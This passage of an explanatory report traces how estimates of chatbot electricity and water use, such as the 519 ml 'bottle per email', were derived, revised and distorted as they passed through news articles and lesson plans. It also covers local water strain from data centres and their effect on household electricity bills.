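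In the journal version, published in June 2025, Li and colleagues argue that their estimate is, if anything, too low. They cite tests in which Llama-3-70B, an open model less than half the size of GPT-3, used about 10 Wh for a medium-sized request, and a model of similar size to GPT-3 used about 16 Wh. But researchers ran those tests on laboratory set-ups, which can use several times as much energy per request as a large commercial service. The tests show that 4 Wh was a reasonable guess for GPT-3 in 2023, but they are poor evidence about chatbots in 2025.

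### 519 millilitres for one email

The *Post*'s figure was for GPT-4, and it made one short email use as much water as about 30 GPT-3 responses. Thier (2025), in *California wildfires raise alarm on water-guzzling AI like ChatGPT*, repeated it for readers of *Fortune*, adding that one email a week for a year would take 27 litres. The *Post* had paired the 519 ml with 0.14 kWh (140 Wh) of electricity, as an OpenAI employee who writes under the name hauntsaninja noted in *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use* (2025). Dividing the water by the electricity gives the rate Ren must have used:

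*519 ml ÷ 0.14 kWh = 3.7 litres per kWh*

The *Post*'s yearly totals give nearly the same rate. Futurism reported that if one in ten working Americans used ChatGPT to write an email every week, the emails would take 435 million litres of water and 121,517 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 3.6 litres per kWh. Li and colleagues' formula gives a slightly higher rate for the American average, 4.2 litres per kWh. Without the PUE, it gives 3.7, so the 0.14 kWh may already have included the electricity for the rest of the building.

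There is nothing strange about a rate of 3.7 litres per kWh. Applying it to the 0.3 Wh that Epoch AI estimated for a ChatGPT query gives:

*0.0003 kWh × 3.7 litres per kWh = 0.0011 litres, or 1.1 ml*

At 1.1 ml each, a 500 ml bottle would cover about 450 queries. Both calculations use the same water rate, so the difference between 519 ml and 1.1 ml, a factor of about 470, comes entirely from their electricity figures. The answer in Epoch AI's query is also longer, at about 400 words, four times the length of the email.

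Some of that difference could be real progress, since Epoch AI was estimating the newer GPT-4o. But two checks suggest that 140 Wh was far too high even for the original GPT-4. The first compares the price of the output with the cost of the electricity. An email of 100 words is about 120 tokens, and OpenAI charged between 0.06 and 0.12 cents for that much GPT-4o output. At six cents per kWh, 140 Wh would cost 0.84 cents, so OpenAI would have spent 7 to 14 dollars on electricity for every dollar it charged. Hauntsaninja, who has an obvious interest in the answer, used GPT-4o's prices although the *Post* had named GPT-4. But the objection also holds for GPT-4. Hauntsaninja says OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-4-quality output about sixfold since 2023, and even six times the GPT-4o price would not have covered the electricity.

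The independent researcher Andy Masley makes the other check in *I might have found the specific way*, using the server's power draw. The kind of server that ran GPT-4 drew about 10 kilowatts. To use 140 Wh, one email would have had to occupy an entire server for 50 seconds, but in practice a server answers many users at once and spends a few seconds on each answer.

### Where the 140 watt-hours came from

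The *Post* did not explain the electricity figure, and Masley has tried to infer its origin from Ren's other public statements. In a podcast interview, Ren had said that people commonly believed GPT-4 to have 1.8 trillion parameters, but that researchers had energy data only for small open models, so he had interpolated. He also said that two GPT-4 emails would use as much energy as driving a Tesla Model 3 for a mile. That is about 273 Wh, or 137 Wh per email, which is very close to the *Post*'s number.

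Masley then looked for the small model. Ren had talked about Llama-3-70B in the same interview, and a later paper by Ren and colleagues gave 17 Wh for 500 words from that model. At that rate, a 150-word email, the middle of the range Ren mentioned, would need 5.1 Wh. GPT-4's rumoured 1.8 trillion parameters are about 26 times Llama's 70 billion, and 26 times 5.1 Wh is 133 Wh.

If Ren did work this way, Masley sees four errors:

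- GPT-4 probably used only about 280 billion of its parameters for each token, four times Llama's number, which makes the scaling about six times too steep.
- Ren's team stretched measurements of shorter answers to 500 words in simple proportion, where the data suggested a smaller increase. This adds a factor of 1.5.
- The measurements came from the laboratory tests that overstate commercial energy use by 4 to 20 times.
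- The *Post* applied a figure for about 150 words to an email of 100, another factor of 1.5.

Multiplied together, these errors give an overestimate of 54 to 270 times, though Masley admits they are not fully independent. Dividing by that factor leaves 0.5 to 2.6 Wh for a GPT-4 email, or about 2 to 10 ml of water at 3.7 litres per kWh.

Ren has given a different account. According to an email from Ren in Sentient's *Everyone's Talking About ChatGPT's Water Use*, the energy estimate came from the mid-2024 version of EcoLogits. This public calculator estimates the energy use of AI models, including closed ones whose developers publish little. Its output from the period fits Ren's account well. Science Feedback ran the calculator for *Training and using ChatGPT uses a lot of energy*, its fact-check of a claim from February 2025, and got 55 Wh for GPT-4 to write a single tweet. If a tweet is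 about 50 tokens, that is 1.1 Wh per token, so a 100-word email of 120 to 135 tokens would use 130 to 150 Wh.

EcoLogits is the likelier source of the 140 Wh figure, because Ren knows where the number came from and Masley had to guess. The podcast remark is consistent with this, since EcoLogits also extrapolates from benchmark results. If EcoLogits is the source, Masley's steps through Llama-3-70B are probably wrong, but his price and hardware checks still support his case that 140 Wh is too high. The figure was not an odd one to use at the time. Anne-Laure Ligozat, a computer scientist who studies the environmental effects of digital technology, told Science Feedback that EcoLogits had a sound method and probably gave the correct order of magnitude, though with high uncertainty.

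### What the companies count

Google estimates that the median Gemini text prompt uses 0.26 ml of water, or about five drops. Elsworth and colleagues took the prompt's 0.24 Wh of energy, subtracted 0.02 Wh of building overhead, and multiplied the rest by 1.15 litres per kWh, the average on-site water consumption of Google's data centres. They did not count water used at power plants or in chip factories.

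The *Post*'s 519 ml is about 2,000 times Google's figure. The *Post* assumed 140 Wh of electricity per query and Google 0.24 Wh, a factor of 580. The *Post*'s water rate was 3.7 litres per kWh, including water used by power plants, and Google's was about 1.1 without it, a factor of 3.4. At the *Post*'s water rate, Google's figure would still have been under 1 ml.

Elsworth and colleagues describe Google's figure of 0.26 ml as orders of magnitude below earlier estimates of 45 and 50 ml, but that comparison mixes system boundaries. The 50 ml comes from the top of Li and colleagues' range, where more than nine-tenths of the water is off-site. The matching on-site figure is their American average of 2.2 ml, about eight times Google's. An eightfold improvement between GPT-3 and a 2025 model is still large, but it is far smaller than the 190-fold improvement readers would get by dividing 50 by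 0.26.

OpenAI's figure comes from a parenthesis in *The Gentle Singularity*, where Altman (2025) wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.000085 gallons (0.32 ml) of water. He did not say what this covers. He also put electricity use at 0.34 Wh per query, which works out to 0.95 litres of water per kWh. That is close to Google's on-site rate and less than a third of what the American grid consumes off site, so the figure almost certainly leaves out water used at power plants.

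Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) is the source of the 45 ml in Google's comparison, which it reports for a 400-token answer from the company's assistant, Le Chat. The figure covers much more than Google's. Mistral carried out a life-cycle analysis with a consultancy and the French ecological transition agency, counting the manufacture of the servers as well as their electricity but leaving out users' own devices. A separate figure of 281,000 cubic metres covers training the Mistral Large 2 model and 18 months of its use.

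Mistral AI has not published how the 45 ml divides between manufacturing and electricity. If all of it came from electricity at Li and colleagues' American rate, the answer would have used almost 11 Wh, whereas Epoch AI's formula gives about 0.24 Wh for an answer of that length. Manufacturing may explain much of the difference, and Mistral reports that hardware accounts for a significant share of its total impacts. Mistral had to approximate that share because there is no reliable inventory of what goes into making an AI chip, and it calls the study a first approximation. Li and colleagues left manufacturing out of their estimate because public data was lacking, but they note that Apple attributes 99 per cent of its water footprint to its supply chain.

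### Ren's revised figure

Ren told Sentient that the 2024 number was the best estimate available at the time but "should not be used to describe general AI/ChatGPT or today's optimized systems". In emails to Masley in the spring of 2026, Ren put an average chatbot response at about 15 ml, including off-site water. Masley says roughly 5 ml of that is used in the data centre itself. He has since told the Carnegie Endowment in an interview (2026) that current models probably use about a thirtieth of the bottle per prompt.

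Masley and Ren agree that the bottle is out of date, but not on much else. Ren remains more worried about AI's total water use, and Ren's 15 ml is still well above what the metered electricity data imply. At 3.7 to 4.2 litres per kWh, 15 ml corresponds to about 4 Wh per response, the same as the 2023 assumption for GPT-3 and some 15 times Google's median. Ren may have divided the old figure of 519 ml by 33, the reduction Google reported for its own energy per prompt, which gives 15.7 ml. If so, the new figure would still contain most of the 2024 overestimate. Ren may also mean a longer response than Google's median prompt, or a mean rather than a median.

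EcoLogits has changed too, and now gives 6.11 ml for an email from the free version of ChatGPT, which Sentient describes as about a teaspoon. Ren attributes the drop to changes in the calculator's method and to newer data. Free Press Journal's *AI Could Use Water Equal To 1.3 Billion People By 2030* reports a higher recent figure from the United Nations, about 29 ml for one text prompt, roughly double Ren's.

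| Figure | Date | System and task | Water counted | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.9 ml | 2023 | GPT-3, medium-length response, U.S. average | On-site and off-site | Li and colleagues |
| 519 ml | September 2024 | GPT-4, 100-word email | On-site and off-site | Ren, for *The Washington Post* |
| 5 ml | October 2024 | ChatGPT, whole conversation | On-site and off-site | Goedecke |
| 0.32 ml | June 2025 | ChatGPT, "average query" | Not stated; probably on-site | Altman |
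| 45 ml | July 2025 | Le Chat, 400-token answer | Life cycle, including server manufacture | Mistral AI |
| 0.26 ml | August 2025 | Gemini, median text prompt | On-site | Elsworth and colleagues |
| 15 ml | Spring 2026 | Average chatbot response | On-site (about 5 ml) and off-site | Ren |
| 6.11 ml | 2026 | ChatGPT, one email | Not stated | EcoLogits, in Sentient |

### Whether to count the power plant's water

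Ren objected to Google's estimate of five drops per query as soon as it appeared, saying of the company, "They're just hiding the critical information," in a PC Gamer article of the same title. The dispute was still going in November 2026, when Mukherjee (2026) wrote in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* that the real figure was far higher once power plants were counted.

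One argument for counting off-site water is that it makes up most of the total: 87 per cent in Li and colleagues' American average, and 60 per cent for data centres according to the International Energy Agency, cited by PC Gamer. Another is that on-site figures reward the wrong choice. A company that replaces its cooling towers with dry coolers cuts its on-site water use to zero, but the extra electricity may use more water elsewhere, and an on-site figure would show only the reduction. Li and colleagues note that companies already report the carbon emitted by the power plants that supply them, and they want the same practice for water. Meta already does this, reporting 3.7 litres of off-site consumption per kWh in 2023. Google's paper is inconsistent because its carbon figure includes emissions from generating the electricity, while its water figure covers only the data centre.

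Masley's main objection is about dams. About 65 per cent of Washington State's electricity is hydroelectric, and the water that researchers attribute to it evaporates from reservoirs, which would lose the same amount without the data centre. Masley calculates that excluding this evaporation cuts Washington's figure from 47.5 ml per response to about 5.5 ml. Across the United States, reservoirs account for roughly half the water consumed per kWh. As Sentient notes, researchers already apply this reasoning to meat, usually excluding rainfall from its water footprint because the rain would have fallen anyway. The argument is strong for reservoirs but does not cover the other half of the water, because gas and coal plants evaporate more when they run harder to supply a data centre.

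A data centre in Loudoun County, Virginia, may draw power from a coal plant in West Virginia, Masley told Sentient, so a combined figure also doesn't show how much water either place is losing. A county deciding whether its own supply can support a new data centre needs the on-site figure, given as the site's total on a hot day rather than an average per question.

Adding off-site water raises Google's number less than the argument might suggest. At the American average of 3.1 litres per kWh, 0.24 Wh of electricity adds 0.75 ml, for a total of about 1 ml. Without reservoirs, the total is about 0.64 ml, and the International Energy Agency's 60 per cent share gives almost the same result. These are estimates for an average grid, and the grids that supply Google's data centres may use more or less water.

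Anyone who counts off-site water for a chatbot also has to count it for whatever they compare it with. An hour of television uses 100 Wh, and at the same American rate, power plants consume about 310 ml of water to generate that. On that basis, Ren's 15 ml equals about three minutes of television, and the *Post*'s 519 ml would have equalled an hour and forty minutes.

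## Which claims about AI's energy and water use are unsettled

Researchers broadly agree on how much electricity a typical chatbot question uses. They also broadly agree that AI's total electricity use is rising, but they disagree about whether data centres raise household electricity bills. Nobody yet knows how much electricity data centres will use in 2030. The table sorts eight common claims by how well the evidence supports them, and its last column gives the reason for any remaining dispute.

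| Claim | Support | What remains open | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical text query uses a few tenths of a watt-hour | Strong, for short typed questions | The energy of long, reasoning and agent tasks | Missing data; the tasks keep changing |
| A chatbot answer uses a bottle of water | Poor; even its source calls it out of date | Whether the figure is nearer 1 ml or 15 ml | Different system boundaries; missing data |
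| AI uses more electricity each year | Strong | AI's share of the data centre total | Missing data |
| Data centres will use about 1,000 TWh in 2030 | A projection, so nobody can check it yet | The rate of growth | The outcome lies in the future |
| Data centres strain some local water supplies | Strong | Which places, and how badly | Missing data |
| Data centres use a large share of America's water | Poor | The exact share | Different system boundaries |
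| Data centres raise household bills | Mixed | Where, when and by how much | Experts disagree about the cause; conditions are changing |
| A person's chatbot use is a small part of that person's electricity use | Strong for typed questions, poor for heavy users of agents | How many people use agents heavily | Missing data; habits are changing |

### Why a small query and a large total are compatible

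The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours. To get from a single question to a yearly total, a reader only has to multiply. In early 2025, people sent ChatGPT about a billion messages a day. At Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh each, that gives:

*0.3 Wh × 1 billion messages × 365 days = 109.5 billion Wh, or 0.11 TWh a year*

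That is about as much as 10,000 American homes use in a year, but only one part in 4,400 of the data centre total of 485 TWh. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) estimates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 per cent of that total.

Typed questions therefore account for very little of the 485 TWh. Data centres also store files and run websites, streaming and business software, and some AI tasks use much more electricity than chat. At the rate Hausfather estimated, 170 kWh in eight weeks, one person's coding agent would use about 1,100 kWh in a year. A hundred thousand people using agents that heavily would use about as much electricity as a billion ChatGPT messages a day.

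AI's total electricity use can also rise while each task uses less. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025. That would require the amount of AI work to grow about fifteenfold (15 × 0.1 = 1.5). Such growth is plausible, because the main providers reported three times as many active users, and a video or agent task can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. It is therefore well established that AI's electricity use is rising, but the amount is less certain because outsiders can't see how much AI work companies run in their ordinary data centres.

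### Projections for 2028 and 2030

In April 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 per cent of the world's electricity. By November the projection was about 1,000 TWh, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). The November figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), so it depends on governments following the policies they have announced.

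Data centre electricity demand would have to grow by about 15.6 per cent a year to rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 1,000 TWh in 2030. It grew by 17 per cent in 2025, but by an average of 12 per cent a year over the five years to 2024. The 2030 total would be about 855 TWh if demand grew by 12 per cent a year, and about 1,200 TWh if it grew by 20 per cent. The starting point is also an estimate. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, which put the 2024 total at 415 TWh, reports substantial uncertainty about current consumption as well as future demand.

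Projections of data centres' electricity use in the United States span wide ranges. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab) estimated in a 2024 report for the Department of Energy that American data centres used about 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023, figures quoted in the Institute for Energy Research's *Have data centers increased the price of electricity* (2026). Berkeley Lab projected that they would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7 to 12 per cent of the country's electricity, up from 4.4 per cent in 2023. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, puts the share at 4.5 per cent in 2024 and projects 9 to 17 per cent in 2030. The high end of each projection is nearly twice the low end, although the two organisations' estimates of recent use are close.

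The forecasts vary widely partly because companies will not finish every data centre they announce, and shortages of memory chips, gas turbines and grid connections could delay the rest. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a literature review from Columbia University, calls the forecasts "highly divergent and uncertain". In its base case, the IEA expects data centres to account for almost half of the growth in American electricity demand to 2030, but that share depends on the same guesses about how many data centres will be built and when.

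### Water: a small national share and large local peaks

American data centres consume 17 to 19 billion gallons of water a year on site, according to *Water & Data Centers* (2026) by the Water Foundation, which campaigns for tighter rules on data centres. That is a small amount nationally. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) project in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* that by 2030 data centres could withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons a year, or 0.6 to 1.1 per cent of all withdrawals by public water systems, and about half that if cooling becomes much more efficient.

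Data centres' water use is much larger if it includes the water used to generate their electricity, but it is still a small share of American water withdrawals. The Water Foundation cites an estimate of 211 billion gallons for 2023, more than ten times the on-site figure. Steam-driven power plants account for about 42.5 per cent of American water withdrawals, and data centres use about 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity. Multiplying these percentages gives data centres a share of roughly 2 per cent of withdrawals.

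Data centres' share of national water use is a poor guide to their effect on a particular town, because towns can't easily move water over long distances and data centres need the most water on the hottest days. The peaking factor, which is water use on the busiest day divided by the daily average, is 1.5 to 2.5 for typical users. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* finds that it often reaches 6 for data centres and sometimes exceeds 10. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) gives an extreme example, a Microsoft site in Wisconsin that requested 700,000 gallons for its peak day but uses an average of 23,000 a day. That average comes to only about 8 million gallons a year, but the local system still needs pipes and treatment works that can deliver 700,000 in a day.

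Many water systems have little spare capacity. In 2006, the year of the latest federal survey, the average system serving 10,000 to 50,000 people had 0.84 million gallons a day of spare treatment capacity on its busiest day. In Newton County, Georgia, a representative of the water authority replied "we just don't have the water" when a data centre developer asked for 6 million gallons a day.

The Dalles, an Oregon city of about 16,200 people, has unusually good records of water use by Google, its largest user. The city fought for 13 months to keep them secret before settling with *The Oregonian*, according to WaterWatch's *Google's Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show*. Google's use rose from 104 million gallons in 2012 to 434 million in 2024, while the population grew by 12 per cent, according to OPB (2026), the state's public broadcaster. OregonLive's *More Oregon water for Google's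 data centers, more concern over secrecy* (2026) reports that Google used nearly 550 million gallons in 2025, almost 40 per cent of the city's water.

The consequences of this water use are disputed, though the amounts are not. The city wants to enlarge a reservoir that takes water from a Mount Hood river system, and environmental groups fear for threatened fish. The mayor, Richard Mays, said that "Google is really not a factor in this at all". But the OPB article *As Google’s water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (2026) notes that the city's 2024 water plan allows at least a million gallons a day for an unnamed industrial user, the same amount as Google uses. Google has also paid for $28 million of water works and donated groundwater rights, which together give the city another 100 million gallons a year. The Columbia Gorge News reports that this is more than the new data centres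 will need, but Google's use grew by about 116 million gallons between 2024 and 2025 alone.

Hillsboro, also in Oregon, has a cluster of data centres and no comparable problem. The city's *Data Centers Fact Sheet* (City of Hillsboro, 2026) reports that they received about 111 million of the 6.3 billion gallons the city used in 2025, or 1.76 per cent. It gives a treatment capacity of 41.7 million gallons a day and a peak of about 30 million. So data centres strain some local supplies but not all, and nobody can yet list all the places affected. *Oregon data centers by the numbers* (Buckley, 2026) reports that the state's 111 data centres use 23 per cent of its power, but that the data on their water use has major gaps.

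### Whether data centres raise household bills

Specialists disagree most about how data centres affect electricity prices. Data centres could raise prices by adding to demand, because grid operators then turn to more expensive power stations and the wholesale price goes up.

To see how a data centre could lower or raise electricity prices, suppose a utility sells a billion kWh a year, with fixed costs of $100 million a year for power stations and lines and fuel costs of 5 cents per kWh. It has to charge 15 cents per kWh, 10 for the fixed costs and 5 for fuel. If a data centre then buys another 250 million kWh a year, the fixed costs fall to 8 cents per kWh, so even if fuel rises to 6 cents, the price falls to 14 cents. But if the grid was already full and the utility has to spend another $40 million a year on new equipment, the price rises to 17.2 cents, with fuel still at 6 cents.

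Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, tried to measure which effect was stronger in American states between 2015 and 2024. Comparing states directly could mislead, because companies may build data centres where they expect power to stay cheap. The researchers needed something that attracts data centres but has no other connection with electricity prices, so they used the length of interstate highway planned in each state in 1947. Data centres tend to be built near fibre-optic cables, which follow those highways. After adjusting for population and economic output, they estimated that each doubling of data centre capacity lowered household electricity prices by 3.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of 1.4 to 12.1.

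That is good evidence against a large average rise in those years, but weaker evidence that prices fell. Ordinary comparisons between and within states gave effects close to zero, so the size of the estimated fall depends on the highway method. Highway length may also reflect how spread out a state's customers are, which affects the cost of power lines. Watten and Blanford work for EPRI, whose industry gains from selling more electricity.

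Berkeley Lab researchers found that states where electricity demand grew tended to have below-average price rises. This correlation covers all electricity demand, not just demand from data centres, so it does not show that data centres lowered prices. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the consultancy E3, notes an exception to the pattern in the territory of PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the mid-Atlantic. It also cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average rise in electricity rates in some counties after their first data centre arrived.

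Conditions may have changed since 2024. Retail electricity prices rose 2.5 per cent faster than inflation in 2025, and Storrow (2026), in *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate*, suggests that demand from data centres may have begun to outpace some regional grids. Watten and colleagues warn that their result could reverse if gas turbines and transformers run short, or if utilities build for data centres that never open.

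Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled what would happen if Texas connected 371 announced projects by 2030. In one representative case, household electricity cost 1.64 cents more per kWh, or about $174 a year for a home that uses 10,600 kWh. Higher wholesale prices caused 68 per cent of the increase and transmission charges the rest. Allowing new gas plants near the data centres cut the increase to 0.92 cents. Texas may well not get all 371 projects, so these figures are not a forecast of bills.

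The Texas model and the highway study are compatible, because the Texas model concerns a grid that has to expand quickly and the highway study covers a decade when most grids had spare capacity. The IEA likewise expects prices to rise where supply is tight and possibly fall where there is a surplus. The claim that data centres raise household bills can therefore be judged only for a specific place and time.

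### Which quantity should guide policy

People who rely on per-query figures, such as Masley, argue that these figures show how small personal use is. Someone who types ten questions a day, at 0.3 Wh each, uses about 1.1 kWh a year, or about 0.01 per cent of an American home's electricity. If schools teach pupils that chatbots are a major part of their footprint, pupils may give up something trivial and ignore heating, driving and food, where a change would matter.

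Critics can reply that the calculation applies only to typed questions. At 1,100 kWh a year, Hausfather's coding agent would use about a tenth as much electricity as a home. Critics can also point out that any one person's share of almost any collective problem is small. That is also true of television, so it is no reason to start with chatbots.

*Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, which Ren co-wrote, makes a strong case for looking at individual sites and peak use instead of yearly averages per query. Harm to a water system happens in one place, often on one hot day, and a yearly average leaves out both. The same water use per query could be harmless in Hillsboro and impossible to supply in Newton County. On hot summer days, cooling with water also cuts a data centre's electricity use by 25 to 35 per cent, by the companies' own figures, so a county that insists on dry cooling adds to the load on the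 grid when it is under most stress. Han and colleagues want companies to report their peak use, which they rarely disclose.

Defenders of per-query figures can answer that totals mislead too. Data centre totals overstate what AI uses because they include much of the rest of the internet, and "550 million gallons" means little without the size of the city's supply. Money can also solve some local problems, but it does not remove the delay in expanding supply. One company has committed up to $400 million to water works for its Louisiana data centres, and Han and colleagues value the new capacity needed nationwide at around $10 billion, a small sum beside the industry's spending. Yet one Indiana data centre may have to wait until 2031 for its full water supply, and a utility can need 20 years to bring a new source into use.

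For permits, electricity tariffs and reporting rules, there is a stronger case for using total consumption, consumption at each site and peak demand, because a county has to supply the whole data centre. For advice to an individual, the per-query figure is more relevant, provided it matches the kind of task. Google's figure of five drops of water per prompt is therefore no reason to approve a data centre in a dry county. Water records from The Dalles also don't give a pupil in another state a reason to avoid asking a chatbot a question.

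## How the figures reached news reports, lesson plans and bills

Few of the people who repeat the 3 Wh figure or the bottle of water have seen the calculation behind it. Most got it from an article whose writer got it from another article, and the wording shifts a little each time. The neurologist Steven Greenberg studied this process in medical research, where outsiders can trace each repetition through its references. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced the belief that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid and are injured by it. Beta amyloid is a protein known from Alzheimer's disease.

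### How citation built up a belief

Greenberg searched PubMed for every English-language paper that addressed the claim. He found 242, mapped the 675 citations between them, and marked each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. He then compared four influential papers whose data supported the claim, all from one laboratory, with six whose data weakened or refuted it. Three of the six covered 35 patients in total. Researchers had found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of these patients and five or fewer in each of the others, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to the ten papers, and nobody had published a rebuttal of the other six.

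The belief then spread mostly through papers that contained no data on it. Between 1996 and 2007 the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold to 636, while critical ones reached only 21. About 63 per cent of all citation chains ran through a single review article. Greenberg calls this growth without data "amplification". He also found that later papers could restate a guess as fact. One team wrote that certain deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited that team when stating that the deposits come before the damage. Nine of the 37 citations on this timing were to papers that did not discuss it. Greenberg obtained nine grant proposals that the U.S. National Institutes of Health had funded, and eight contained similar distortions.

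Greenberg studied one belief about one disease and had to judge what each citation meant, although a colleague checked 17 per cent of the papers. He did no experiments to test the claim itself. His method can show that confidence in a claim has outgrown the evidence, but not that the claim is false. It is also harder to apply to AI's energy use, because journalists and teachers often give no reference, and a researcher then has to piece the chain together from matching numbers.

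### How 3 watt-hours gained authority

The 3 Wh figure is an estimate of electricity use that de Vries derived in 2023 from a remark about cost. In May 2024 EPRI's researchers wrote that AI queries "are estimated to require" ten times the electricity of a Google search. They took every bar in their chart of electricity per request from one reference, and the bars for ChatGPT and BLOOM, 2.9 and 3.96 Wh, match the numbers in de Vries's article. In its press release for the report, EPRI (2024) dropped the word "estimated" and wrote that AI queries "require approximately ten times the electricity of traditional internet searches".

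Whether later writers kept the word "estimated" depended on what they copied. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, quoted the report's own sentence, including the word. Information for Practice, a site hosted by New York University, left it out and named EPRI, "a nonprofit research firm", as the authority.

Journalists also credited the figure to different bodies. In June 2024 The Star's *Power grab* (2024) named Goldman Sachs and EPRI as sources for the tenfold ratio. On 1 February 2025 AFP's *Generative AI's environmental impact in figures* (2025) stated that "every request" to ChatGPT consumes 2.9 Wh and credited the International Energy Agency with the comparison. Six days later Epoch AI published its estimate of 0.3 Wh. In mid-March Trindade Pereira (2025), writing for Euronews, still gave 2.9 Wh, crediting EPRI. Someone who read all three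 articles could reasonably think that three institutions agreed, but the 2.9 Wh comes from a single calculation that de Vries had introduced with "at most".

Some writers then multiplied the 2.9 Wh figure by the number of daily searches. Trindade Pereira wrote that nine billion searches a day would add nearly 10 TWh a year. Tom's Hardware, citing the IEA, wrote that Google's use would rise from 1 TWh to at least 11. But nine billion requests a day at 2.9 Wh total 9.5 TWh a year. If chatbot answers replaced ordinary searches, which use about 1 TWh a year by the 2009 figure, the increase would be 8.5 TWh. The larger sums are right only if Google ran both an ordinary search and a chatbot for every question.

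According to Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?*, the IEA's latest report quotes Google's and OpenAI's own, much lower figures, and its estimate for replacing all conventional searches with simple AI queries is now under 4 TWh. Older articles that cite the IEA for the higher figures remain online.

For *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues read 100 articles that Google News returned in April 2025 for "ChatGPT energy consumption". Of these, 53 gave the 3 Wh figure or the tenfold ratio, and another 22 gave some other precise number for a query. Only five urged caution or called for more transparency. The sample doesn't separate articles written before Epoch AI's estimate from those written afterwards, so it can't show how many ignored better evidence. The sample does show that journalists rarely passed on the uncertainty that de Vries had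 stressed from the start.

The same researchers traced an older claim, that training an AI model emits as much carbon dioxide as five cars do in their lifetimes. Emma Strubell, one of the four, had calculated that figure with colleagues in 2019 for a procedure that uses an unusually large amount of computation to search automatically for the best model design. After a widely shared tweet, journalists applied the figure to AI training in general, although the same 2019 paper included a training run that emitted 26 pounds of carbon dioxide. The figure was wrong for most AI models in 2019 and is now far too low for the largest ones, since Meta has reported emissions for its Llama 3 models that are 40 times as high.

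### What writers dropped from the bottle

The first detail to disappear from the bottle of water claim was the number of responses it covers. Li and colleagues had estimated one bottle for 10 to 50 responses from GPT-3. The *Post*'s 519 ml for one email was a new calculation by Ren for GPT-4. *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle* (Crouse, 2024) merged the two by saying that the *Post* based its reporting on the paper by Li and colleagues, whose estimate is about thirty times lower. Greenberg found similar citations in the medical papers, where the source exists but does not support the sentence. Some versions, such as the Indiana handout, still suggest more than one response by attributing the bottle to a whole "conversation".

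In *Fortune*, Thier changed a different denominator. The *Post* had imagined one in ten working Americans, about 16 million people, writing a weekly email with ChatGPT. Thier described the 16 million as "one in 10 U.S. residents", although a tenth of the country's residents would be about twice that.

*A bottle of water per email*, a brief Fresh Water News notice on the site of a Colorado water-education group, attributed the bottle to "one 100-word, AI-generated email" without naming the model. It described the bottle as the water needed to keep servers cool, although most of Ren's 519 ml was probably water that power plants use.

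Readers can easily lose track of an estimate's date because publishers reissue articles. *Fortune* first ran Thier's piece in September 2024, days after the *Post*'s story, and published it again in January 2025 under a headline about the California wildfires. In the spring of 2026, Ren said that the estimate was out of date. On 11 June, ECOticias (2026) reported that an email written with ChatGPT may use about 17.6 fluid ounces (520 ml) of water. The writer added that this was not a meter reading, but didn't say that the estimate was for a 2024 model.

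People who repeat a range tend to keep only its highest value. Tom's Hardware reported that one GPT-4 email used from 235 ml of water in Texas to 1,408 ml in Washington State, but its headline gave only the higher figure, as "up to 3 bottles". The Washington figure is also the weakest in the range, because much of it is evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs. If excluding that evaporation cut the GPT-4 figure in the same proportion as Masley's GPT-3 figure, an email in Washington would use about 160 ml, less than one in Texas.

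The two claims sometimes appear side by side although they contradict each other. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT energy emergency* gives 2.9 Wh per ChatGPT request. The next sentence uses "That means" to introduce a total of 121,517 megawatt-hours a year for 17 million people who each send one request a week. Those people would send 884 million requests a year, so the total implies about 137 Wh per request, 47 times the article's own figure. At 2.9 Wh, the total would be about 2,560 megawatt-hours.

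### What teachers are told

Teaching materials draw on the same articles, and some include calculations that a class could use to find the errors. Edutopia's *Teaching the Environmental Impact of AI Through PBL* (2025), a guide to a secondary school project, gives 0.42 Wh for a GPT-4 query. This is one of the lower published estimates and is far better supported than 3 Wh, but researchers made it for the newer GPT-4o. The guide also gives 0.34 Wh for "GPT 3.5 queries, as reported by OpenAI". Altman's 0.34 Wh was for the average ChatGPT query in June 2025, and he did not name a model.

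The guide's worked example multiplies 0.42 Wh by 2,000 queries to get 840 Wh, which at the guide's emission rate produces about as much carbon dioxide as driving 1.5 miles. A pupil who asks ten questions on each of 200 school days would therefore cause about the same emissions as one short car trip. That is a useful lesson, but it seems inconsistent with the guide's opening complaint that pupils don't grasp the "massive environmental cost" of using AI. The guide also compares the electricity used by hundreds of millions of daily queries at this rate with that used by more than 35,000 American homes. Even 900 million queries a day at 0.42 Wh would use only as much electricity as about 13,000 homes, so the 35,000 figure must rest on longer queries or some other assumption that teachers can't see.

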